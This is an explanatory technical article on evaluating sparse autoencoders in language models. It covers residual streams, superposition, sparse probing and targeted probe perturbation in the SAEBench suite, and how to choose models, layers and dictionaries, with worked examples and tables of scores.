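# Sparse Probing and Targeted Probe Perturbation: Testing Whether Learned Features in a Language Model's Residual Stream Are Useful

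## Residual streams, learned features and what it means for a feature to be useful

Sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) are two tests of whether a sparse autoencoder has found recognisable concepts inside a language model. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few learned features. By looking at the texts that activate a feature, people can often give it a name such as "French", "legal language" or "computer code". The SAE doesn't receive these names during training, so a feature may match a human concept closely, loosely or not at all. Sparse probing measures how accurately a handful of features detects a known concept. TPP deletes a concept's features and compares the damage to that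 concept's detector with the damage to detectors for other concepts. Both tests belong to the *SAEBench* suite (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs.

### The residual stream and superposition

The activations come from a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a starting vector, its embedding. Each layer then computes two more vectors for the token. One comes from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer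 l as

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where h is the token's running vector, a the attention output and f the feed-forward output. The layer adds to the old vector and never replaces it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and every later layer takes its input from it. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative.

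There is no reason to expect each number in the residual stream to stand for one thing. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour but completely different coordinates. The neurons inside a feed-forward block are more likely to stand for one thing each, because the block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which distinguishes those axes from other directions. Even there, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

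The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and allowing some overlap between directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes what Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call interference: when one feature is active, others look faintly active too. Interference stays low if features are rare, because overlapping features then seldom occur together. In one of their experiments, a tiny network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were common, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. Once each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, so any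 single axis through the space picks up several features at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call their networks toys and say it is unclear how much carries over to real ones. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, later found signs of superposition in the early layers of Pythia, a family of small open language models. There, a combination of neurons represents the compound "social security", though each neuron is also active on many unrelated phrases.

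### Sparse autoencoders

If a model has packed many sparse features into few dimensions, a second network might be able to unpack them. In its basic form the SAE takes an activation vector x and computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

From here on, h stands for the SAE's internal vector. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent, loosely called a learned feature, has an activation value, which is its entry in h, and a direction, which is its column in W_D. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a bias plus the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation value. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary, and the number of directions is its width. Dictionaries are usually much wider than the residual stream. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026)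 trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, or 32 latents per dimension.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the activation values multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. Without the penalty, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could copy its input through and learn nothing of interest. Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Most published SAEs have an L0 between 20 and 200, so well over 99% of the latents in a wide dictionary are zero on a typical token.

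The common SAE variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The ReLU SAE, described above, uses a penalty that also shrinks activation values below what they should be. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations on each token. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one. JumpReLU sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Matryoshka SAEs train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so that they can keep latents for broad concepts alongside latents for narrow ones.

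### Probes and zero ablation, with numbers

Both tests rely on linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that computes the score w·x + b, where x is the input, w holds one weight per input number, and b is a bias. It predicts that the concept is present when the score is above zero. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples. An ordinary probe takes the whole activation vector as input, while a sparse probe takes only k chosen latents or neurons.

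Suppose the stream had three dimensions and the SAE two latents. (A real SAE has more latents than dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.) The French latent has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the legal latent has direction (0.8, −0.6, 0), the encoder uses the same two directions, and all the SAE's biases are zero. A token from a French contract produces the activation x = (3.4, 1.2, 0.5). Then:

- The French latent's activation value is 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 3.
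- The legal latent's is 0.8 × 3.4 − 0.6 × 1.2 = 2.
- The reconstruction is 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) = (3.4, 1.2, 0), which misses the 0.5 in the third coordinate. The squared error is 0.25, and two latents are active.

French contributes 1.8 to the leading coordinate of 3.4, and law contributes 1.6. An English contract with a legal activation of 4.25 would produce the same 3.4, so nobody could detect French from that coordinate alone. A sparse probe with k = 1 that takes the French latent as its input can separate the two texts with any cut-off between 0 and 3.

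Zero ablation means setting chosen latents to zero and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For TPP, Karvonen and colleagues set aside the reconstruction error, zero the latents, decode, and add the error back. In the example, this subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) from x and leaves in place the 0.5 that the SAE never captured. We can now add two ordinary probes to the example, one for French with weights (0.5, 1, 0) and bias −1.5, and one for legal language with weights (1, −0.5, 0) and bias −1.

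| Intervention | Activation | French probe | Legal probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3.4, 1.2, 0.5) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| French latent set to zero | (1.6, −1.2, 0.5) | −1.9 | 1.2 |
| Legal latent set to zero | (1.8, 2.4, 0.5) | 1.8 | −0.4 |

Deleting the French latent pushes the French probe's score below zero. The legal probe's score also falls, from 1.8 to 1.2, but its classification is still correct. TPP makes this kind of comparison using accuracies over many texts instead of single scores.

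Rai and colleagues use "zero ablation" more broadly, to mean replacing any component's output with zeros. They warn that zero may be a value that never occurred in training, in which case the damage could come from the unfamiliar input. This worry seems milder for SAE latents, since a sparse latent is zero on most tokens anyway, but it still applies because switching off the French latent on a French contract produces an unusual combination.

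### Why a low loss is not enough

Reconstruction error and L0 are easy to measure on any SAE, and most work on better SAEs has mainly reported whether reconstruction improved at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues argue that these metrics are not enough, because an SAE of infinite width with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly without helping anyone understand the model. It would be a lookup table, with one latent for each activation vector that the model can produce.

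The pressure towards sparsity can also make latents worse. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a latent for each concept has two latents active whenever a pig comes up. Training can reduce this to one by turning "mammal" into "mammal except pig" and making the pig latent's direction include the mammal part. This lowers L0 and the training loss without making the reconstruction worse, but the mammal latent no longer activates on pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe another example of this problem, called feature absorption, in which a latent for words starting with S might be active on 95% of such words and fail on an arbitrary 5%.

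A dictionary can't be checked against a language model's true features because, as Chanin notes, nobody has a list of them. Korznikov and colleagues instead generated synthetic activations from 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each sample. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations and gave each the correct width and L0, which nobody knows for a real model. When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained roughly two thirds of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the true directions. A direction counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent exceeded 0.8. By this measure, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

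They also ran a version in which some features were far more common than others, as happens in real text. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. These percentages should not be carried over to real SAEs, because random, independent directions are a crude stand-in for what a language model learns, and TopK's results show that failure is not inevitable. The tie at 71% is the damaging result, because someone who saw only the reconstruction scores could not have identified the SAE that found several times as many features as the others.

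### Readable, removable, used

Researchers therefore fall back on concepts that they can label themselves, and test whether an SAE's latents are useful for something involving those concepts. "Useful" can mean at least three different things here, and they are easy to confuse.

A concept is *readable* from a few latents if those latents are enough to detect it. It is *removable* through a few latents if zeroing them stops a probe trained on the concept from detecting it but leaves probes for other concepts unaffected. The latents are *used* if the model's output depends on them. Sparse probing tests readability, and TPP tests removability. Testing use requires changing the latents inside the running model and measuring the effect on its output.

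A latent can detect a concept even if deleting that latent doesn't remove the concept from the activation. If a dictionary had one latent for French nouns and another for French verbs, either one, averaged over a passage, would detect French well. But deleting the noun latent would leave the verb latent's contribution in the activation, and an ordinary probe might still classify the passage as French. Karvonen and colleagues chose zero ablation because it removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found all the latents that represent it. They contrast it with steering, where changing the values of a few important latents can be enough to change a model's behavior even though many more latents represent the concept. Latents can therefore pass a test of usefulness even if ablating them doesn't fully remove the concept.

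Showing with TPP that a feature can be removed does not show that the model uses it. TPP measures the causal effect of an ablation only on the probe. The probe is a classifier added by the researcher, and no layer of the model takes input from it. SAEBench computes TPP from the SAE and saved activations, without running the model again after the ablation, so a TPP score cannot show whether the ablation would change the model's output.

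Gurnee and colleagues argue that a sparse probe, which has very few inputs, lacks the capacity to memorise incidental correlations, so its success is a more reliable sign that the model represents the feature explicitly and uses it downstream. The argument is persuasive about representation, but the claim about use needs separate evidence. What one layer adds to the residual stream remains until something cancels it, so the stream at a middle layer may well contain information that no later layer needs, and a probe can detect that information as easily as information the model does use.

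Experiments suggest that such mismatches occur. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked the same SAE latents by how strongly a probe's weights aligned with them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Many of the latents that mattered to the probe appeared to be readouts that did little to drive the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately decode the count from the parts of the image that contained objects, but those parts no longer influenced the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same parts did influence the answer, but probes could decode the count from them only weakly. Image models differ considerably from Gemma-2-2B, and that study probed whole activation vectors without using an SAE. Still,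 its results mean that neither a good nor a poor probe score proves whether a model uses a piece of information.

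## Choosing the model, the layer and the dictionary

Before running either test, a researcher has to choose a model, a layer of its residual stream, and an SAE trained on activations from that layer. The model and layer together make up a site, and a handful of sites recur across papers. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench around layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Chanin audited the benchmark at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an open model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) tests a new kind of SAE at layers 12 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

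Layer numbers start at 0, and "layer 12" means the residual stream just after that layer has added its outputs, when 13 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers have run. Papers often call a whole layer a block, so "after block 12" means the same thing.

| Model | Layers in the model | Usual site | Layers already run | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 12 | 13 | 50% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 8 | 9 | 75% |
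| GPT-2 small | 12 | 6 | 7 | 58% |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 8 | 9 | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 20 | 21 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16 | 17 | 53% |

Karvonen and colleagues describe both sites as middle layers. This is accurate for Gemma-2-2B but less so for Pythia-160M, where only three layers come after the site.

### Practical reasons for the standard sites

Both tests need the model's activations, so an outside researcher can only run them on a model with downloadable weights. For example, *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with human participants on how readily they see connections between unrelated facts. The nine models included closed ones such as GPT-5.2, which anyone can question through its public interface. The paper used open-source models for the experiments that changed a model's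 behaviour by adding SAE directions to its activations.

The model also needs SAEs, which most researchers would rather download than train. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, contains JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Llama Scope offers TopK SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) say in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that they chose their models based on the availability of good pretrained SAEs. They ran their main experiments on Gemma-2-2B because it had SAEs at all 26 layers, whereas they found SAEs at only three layers of Mistral-7B.

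Gemma Scope also helps to explain why layers 12 and 20 are so popular. It covers every layer but offers the full range of widths, from 16k to 1M latents, at only three layers per model: 5, 12 and 19 in Gemma-2-2B, and 9, 20 and 31 in Gemma-2-9B. These are almost exactly a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model, which suggests that the designers picked them by position rather than by test results. Anyone who wants to vary the width at a middle layer therefore ends up using layer 12 or layer 20.

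Once a few papers have used a site, later papers have a good reason to use it too, because a close comparison requires matching SAEs that somebody else has already released. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues compared their SAEs with SAEBench's TopK SAEs at the same width and the same five values of L0. They used a SAEBench checkpoint from about 30 million tokens into training because their own SAEs were trained on 28.7 million.

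Some other SAEBench tests are also unsuitable for very small models. Chanin had to leave out RAVEL, which tries to change one fact about an entity without disturbing others, on GPT-2 small because SAEBench has no RAVEL dataset for that model. Gupte and colleagues cite SAEBench's warning that its feature absorption test is reliable only for models with at least 2 billion parameters. Even Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one existing test set for unlearning, the removal of selected knowledge from a model. Gemma-2-2B is probably close to the smallest model on which the whole suite makes sense.

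Computing time also matters, though less than one might expect. Karvonen and colleagues timed the suite on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, using SAEs of width 16k on Gemma-2-2B. Researchers can reuse the setup, which includes collecting activations and training probes, for every SAE at the same site.

| Evaluation | Setup (minutes) | Each SAE (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 15 | 3 |
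| TPP | 5 | 2 |
| SCR | 22 | 6 |
| RAVEL | 45 | 45 |
| All eight evaluations | 152 | 110 |

(The running text of their paper gives totals of 107 and 65 minutes, which match the table if one leaves out RAVEL.)

At these speeds, sparse probing and TPP together take 20 minutes of setup and 5 minutes per SAE. Running both on one SAE at every layer of Gemma-2-2B would take about 11 hours, even if the researcher repeated the setup for each layer. Gemma Scope already has an SAE for each layer, so evaluation time is no reason to test only one. Training takes more compute than evaluation, and a researcher with a new SAE design has to train a new set of SAEs at every site.

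### Are middle layers better?

There is also a scientific argument for choosing a middle layer. After the first few layers, a token's vector has picked up little information from the rest of the text, so it should mostly describe the word itself. By the last few layers, the model has to turn the vector into a prediction of the next token, so the vector should mostly contain information about the output. Abstract concepts, such as the profession of the person in a biography, should be clearest in between. Gupte and colleagues similarly hypothesise that early layers build basic features that middle layers inherit, and that late layers specialise in producing the output.

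If this is right, scores should peak in the middle layers. The best support comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who trained ordinary probes on the last token of each text at different layers and averaged the results over 113 classification datasets. Layer 20 did best in Gemma-2-9B, so they used it for their remaining experiments. Layer 16 did best in Llama-3.1-8B, but only "by a slim margin", so another layer might have worked about as well.

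The layer where an ordinary probe does best may differ from the layer where an SAE captures the concept in the fewest latents, or from the one where ablation removes it most cleanly.

Gupte and colleagues report removal scores at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. Their paper is about pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero, but they also report results for the original model. The table shows a selection of scores, each measured with ten latents ablated. A higher SCR score means that the ablation removed more of an unwanted cue. A TPP score of 0.085 means that the ablation reduced the accuracy of the target concept's probe by about 8.5 percentage points more than it reduced the accuracy of the other probes.

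| Layer | Relative depth | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.149 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.155 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 35% | 0.251 | 0.035 |
| 12 | 50% | 0.292 | 0.025 |
| 16 | 65% | 0.358 | 0.075 |
| 20 | 81% | 0.425 | 0.068 |
| 21 | 85% | 0.416 | 0.085 |
| 25 | 100% | 0.420 | 0.072 |

SCR is highest at layer 20 and TPP at layer 21, rather than in the middle layers, and both stay high through the last layer. Layer 12, the most popular site, ranks 14th of 26 on SCR and 21st on TPP, below layer 0.

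I would not read much into the exact ranking.

SCR falls from 0.394 at layer 15 to 0.299 at layer 17, then rises to 0.425 by layer 20. This looks more like noise than an effect of the model, so averages over groups of layers are safer. SCR averages 0.171 over layers 0 to 8, 0.305 over layers 9 to 17 and 0.389 over layers 18 to 25, and TPP averages 0.027, 0.042 and 0.068 over the same groups. A more serious problem is that each layer has its own SAE, and Gupte and colleagues don't report the L0 of each one. Karvonen and colleagues found that TPP tends to rise with L0, so if the later SAEs were less sparse, that could account for part of the trend.

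When Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench on the Gemma Scope SAEs at three depths, sparse probing scores increased at later layers in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. This seems to conflict with Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that ordinary probes on Gemma-2-9B do best at layer 20. Differences between the studies might explain this. SAEBench averages latents over all the tokens of a text and uses 35 tasks from five datasets, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token and used a much more varied collection of datasets.

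Unlearning shows the opposite pattern, working best at earlier layers. Karvonen and colleagues push latents related to dangerous biology to negative values as the model runs, then check whether it starts getting biology questions wrong. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, the scores were close to zero at every width. A possible explanation comes from a related observation about spelling. Ablating latents at a word's original token stops having any effect once the model has moved information about the word's first letter to the token where it will make its prediction.

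A late layer can therefore do well on sparse probing and TPP even though changing its latents no longer affects the model's answer. For a researcher interested in features the model uses, this is a better reason to avoid late layers than the argument about abstraction. But it doesn't justify layer 12 in particular, and the right cut-off probably depends on the task.

Evidence guided the choice of layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, Karvonen and colleagues justify the choice only with the phrase "middle layers", and otherwise seem to have followed precedent.

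### The SAEBench dictionaries

Gemma Scope is useful for comparing layers, but nearly all its SAEs have the same architecture. To compare architectures, Karvonen and colleagues trained their own SAEs at their two sites, using seven architectures, three widths (4k, 16k and 65k) and six target values of L0 (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640). A full grid would contain 252 SAEs, and they describe the suite as having over 200. The actual L0 values run from 20 to about 1,000, because researchers can set L0 directly only in the TopK variants. For the others, they have to adjust a penalty and measure the resulting L0.

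Every SAE in the suite was trained on the same 500 million tokens from The Pile, a public text collection, in the same order and with the same learning rate and batch size. This makes differences between architectures much easier to interpret than differences between SAEs from separate research groups. The widths are still not perfectly comparable, since larger dictionaries could benefit from more training, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest.

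They also tested some of the SAEs partway through training. Many scores had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens, a tenth of the total. A first look at a new site could reasonably stop there, although small later gains in these scores may still reflect noticeable improvements in the latents.

Karvonen and colleagues consider an L0 of 50 to 150 a reasonable compromise across their tests. They recommend training several SAEs with L0s between 20 and 200 and comparing them with baselines over the same range, because many of the scores depend strongly on sparsity. A difference in scores between one SAE at an L0 of 40 and another at 160 could easily come from sparsity rather than design.

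Even a well-chosen dictionary can give misleading results if it is tested on tokens or a model version that it was not trained on. Some released SAEs, including Gemma Scope, were not trained on special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text, so SAEBench leaves those tokens out. Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights of Gemma-2-2B, starting with the smallest, and kept the original SAEs. At layer 12, SCR fell from 0.292 to 0.102 and TPP from 0.025 to 0.006. A pruning method called Wanda, which also takes the size of each weight's input into account, did much less damage, with scores of 0.218 and 0.024. Someone who unknowingly tested a compressed model could blame the SAE for problems caused by the compression.

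### What a single site can hide

Reconstruction trends are similar at the two SAEBench sites, but results differ on the tests that use labelled concepts (sparse probing, TPP, SCR and feature absorption). The clearest difference is that Matryoshka SAEs have an advantage on SCR in Gemma-2-2B but not in Pythia-160M. A researcher could therefore have wrongly concluded from Pythia alone that nesting dictionaries does nothing for SCR, or from Gemma alone that it helps in general.

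Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model. Their tests rely on a model having robust representations of spelling, professions, demographics and the like, which are probably weaker in a model with 160 million parameters. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues similarly attribute lower probing accuracy on GPT-2 small to its size.

The averages reported by Gupte and colleagues fit this explanation for SCR but not for TPP. Pythia-70M, which is even smaller, has an average SCR of 0.073 across its layers, compared with 0.284 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.324 for Gemma-2-9B. But its average TPP is 0.051, slightly higher than Gemma-2-2B's 0.045. A general weakness in the model's concepts should have lowered both scores. The comparison is rough because the models have different SAEs.

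The SAEBench sites differ in depth and relative dictionary size as well as model size. The Gemma-2-2B site is halfway through its model, and the Pythia-160M site is three quarters of the way through. A 65k dictionary has about 85 latents per residual-stream dimension on Pythia-160M, against 28 on Gemma-2-2B, because Pythia's residual stream has only 768 dimensions. This difference in relative size probably doesn't explain the results. Karvonen and colleagues report that the benefits of Matryoshka SAEs are clearest at the largest width and may shrink or vanish at smaller ones, so a relatively large dictionary should have helped them on Pythia. Depth is harder to rule out. Training the same architectures at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, 77% of the way through, would test whether the Matryoshka advantage holds at a depth like Pythia's.

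### Newer and larger models

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. It gives researchers more sites to choose from, but the usual layer numbers don't carry over. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so its midpoint is around layer 30, and layer 12 is only about a fifth of the way through.

Some findings hold across the model sizes that researchers have compared. In both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, wider Gemma Scope dictionaries reconstruct activations better but do worse on feature absorption, SCR and TPP. Kantamneni and colleagues also reproduced their main results on Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from a different company and has SAEs of a different architecture. However, the SCR advantage of Matryoshka SAEs was absent at 160 million parameters and present at 2 billion.

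There is decent evidence that trends carry over from 2 billion to 9 billion parameters, but also clear evidence that trends from smaller models can fail to. None of these studies reports SAEBench scores for models larger than 9 billion parameters, so although results on Gemma-2-2B may well apply to models many times its size, that is still an assumption.

### A procedure for choosing a site

1. Start with the concept, and train an ordinary probe for it on each candidate model. If the probe does badly at every layer, a poor sparse probing score says little about the SAE, and a larger model is a better choice.
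2. Compare the ordinary probe at roughly a quarter, half and three quarters of the model's depth, using validation data that won't appear in the final test. If the standard layer is close to the best, use it, because it allows comparison with earlier work. If it is clearly worse, the convenience isn't worth it.
3. Pick SAEs trained on that exact model and layer. Use Gemma Scope to compare layers or very large widths and the SAEBench suite to compare architectures. In either case, include several values of L0.
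4. Add a second layer if the conclusion is supposed to apply to the model as a whole, or if the first site is late enough that its latents may no longer affect the output.
5. Add a second model if the conclusion is about an SAE architecture or training method in general. Keep the relative depth and the number of latents per dimension as similar as possible, so that a disagreement has fewer possible causes.

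## Running a sparse probe

A sparse probe takes only a few minutes to run once a researcher has chosen a model, a layer and a dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues developed the method to find individual neurons that respond to a concept, and researchers later applied it to SAEs. The current benchmarks use most of the original procedure and share some of its weaknesses.

### The original experiments on neurons

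Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The concepts included the language of a passage, the programming language of a source file, parts of speech, and facts about people such as their occupation. The probes read neurons inside the feed-forward blocks rather than the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. Each probe could read at most k neurons, and the researchers varied k from 256 down to 1.

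The hard part is choosing which k neurons to read. A set of 16,384 neurons contains about 134 million pairs and roughly ten quintillion groups of five, too many to test. The simplest shortcut scores each neuron by the difference between its average activation on examples with the concept and on examples without it. Others use the mutual information between the neuron's activation and the labels, or the size of the neuron's weight in an ordinary probe with a penalty on large weights.

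Gurnee and colleagues added two methods that select neurons as a group. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many neurons, keeps the ones with the largest weights, and retrains, repeating with a smaller k each time. Optimal sparse probing uses an algorithm that can find a provably best set of neurons, but it is only practical when k is small. With every method, they then fitted a new logistic regression to the selected neurons. The simple difference of averages did about as well as the more complicated methods, which is why Karvonen and colleagues later adopted it for SAEBench.

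The "social security" neurons described earlier came from a test of 21 two-word compounds in the early layers. Many single neurons separated a compound almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of its words, but they also responded to unrelated phrases in a much larger collection of text. The test data didn't contain those unrelated phrases, so a probe with k = 1 scored very well on neurons that did not represent the concept in any useful sense.

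Middle layers looked more promising. The probes found what Gurnee and colleagues call context neurons there, which are active on almost any token in a certain kind of text, such as French, patent documents or Go code. For example, one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responded to the keyword "return" only in Go, although many programming languages have that keyword.

As models grew, probes could read programming languages and facts about people from fewer neurons, while the number needed for parts of speech and compound words changed little. A few very simple properties of text seemed to need fewer neurons in the smallest models. One explanation is that a larger model has room for neurons that represent narrower concepts. For example, it could have separate neurons for capitals in abbreviations, Python constants and online shouting, which would make a general "capitals" neuron less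 necessary.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the models used their context neurons. They fixed a neuron at zero on every token and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Predictions got worse mostly in the neuron's own context. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 feed-forward neurons, removing one neuron increased the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000, the increase was only 0.2%. A neuron that detects French well may therefore have a large effect on the model's predictions or almost none.

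### From neurons to SAE latents

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification datasets on concepts that they expected a good SAE to have learned, such as sentiment and language. Then they fitted a one-input logistic regression to every latent in the dictionary and kept the best result for each dataset:

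$$\min_{i,w,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)+(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\big)\big]$$

Here y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and σ turns the probe's score into a probability. The quantity in the formula is the cross-entropy, which is low when the probe is confident and correct. The input z_i is the latent's value before the SAE sets inactive latents to zero, so it can contain information that this step removes. Trying every latent makes a ranking shortcut unnecessary, but it is easy only for k = 1.

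On GPT-2 small, the best single latents did substantially better than the best single coordinates of the residual stream. Scores first improved and then worsened as L0 increased. For SAEs trained on GPT-4, scores improved during training even though the training used no labels. This suggests that learning to reconstruct activations sparsely also produces latents for recognisable concepts.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their metric relies on "strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". An SAE gets no credit for a real feature that none of the datasets include. They also called the metric "quite noisy". Karvonen and colleagues quote that remark when reporting that their own sparse probing scores fall in a narrow range and do little to distinguish SAE architectures.

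### The procedure

A run starts with a concept and a set of labelled texts. Most benchmarks use one-versus-rest tasks. For example, given biographies of nurses, surgeons, teachers, lawyers and journalists, one task is to separate the nurses' biographies from the rest, and each other profession has its own task.

The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. Gurnee et al. give the example of a probe for politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, a latent for political content in general could be mistaken for a latent for politicians. If the negatives are random words, a latent for people in general could be mistaken for one. Accidental cues can also mislead a probe. Source files often begin with a licence notice, so Gurnee et al. and Karvonen et al. both drop the first 150 characters of each file when testing for programming languages.

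Next, the researcher sets aside some texts for the final test, runs all the texts through the model, and encodes the saved activations with the SAE. This gives one activation per latent per token. The probe takes one value per latent per text, so the researcher averages each latent over the text's tokens (mean pooling), takes its highest value (max pooling), or uses its value on the last token.

The researcher can now rank the latents. Let m⁺ be a latent's average value over the training texts with the concept, and m⁻ its average over the training texts without it. Kantamneni and colleagues give latent i the score

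$$\Delta_i=\lvert m_i^{+}-m_i^{-}\rvert$$

Because the ranking uses the absolute value, a latent that is active only when the concept is absent can also rank highly. The ranking should exclude the test texts. A dictionary may have tens of thousands of latents, so a few will separate any small set of texts by luck. Ranking on the test texts would favor those latents and inflate the probe's test accuracy.

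The k latents with the largest differences become the inputs to a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the concept is present as

$$p=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{i\in I}w_i z_i\Big)$$

where I is the set of selected latents. The last step is to apply this probe to the test texts and measure how well it does.

### The two current protocols

SAEBench contains two versions of this test. Karvonen and colleagues describe the original, and the newer one, sae-probes, is based on experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues. The table gives the settings from their papers, supplemented by Chanin's description of sae-probes.

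| | SAEBench sparse probing | sae-probes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 35, from five datasets | 113, one per dataset |
| Training examples per task | 4,000 | Up to 1,024 |
| Test examples per task | 1,000 | At least 100, on average 1,945 |
| Maximum text length | 128 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Input to the probe | Mean over tokens | Last token |
| Choice of latents | Mean difference | Absolute mean difference |
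| Probe | Logistic regression | L1-regularised logistic regression |
| Values of k | 1, 2 and 5 | Set by the user |
| Classes | At least 20% positive | Balanced |
| Score | Accuracy | AUC, F1 and accuracy |

The five SAEBench datasets cover professions in biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, languages in European Parliament proceedings, programming languages on GitHub, and news topics. The sae-probes tasks are much more varied. They include recognising front-page headlines, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and naming the sport an athlete plays.

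L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights, which can push the weights of unhelpful latents to exactly zero. To choose the strength of this penalty, sae-probes uses cross-validation, without touching the test data. For each candidate strength, it repeatedly fits the probe on part of the training data and checks it on the rest, then keeps the strength that does best.

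AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. F1 combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of positive examples that the probe finds.

The 20% figure for SAEBench most likely describes the data before a balancing step, with the examples used for scoring split roughly evenly between positive and negative. If a test set had 20% positive examples, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time, and a fitted probe should rarely do worse than that. But Karvonen and colleagues report an average accuracy of only 65% for sparse probes on residual-stream coordinates, and published SAE scores at k = 1 are usually below 80% too. With an even split, guessing gives 50%, so an accuracy of 75% is a respectable result.

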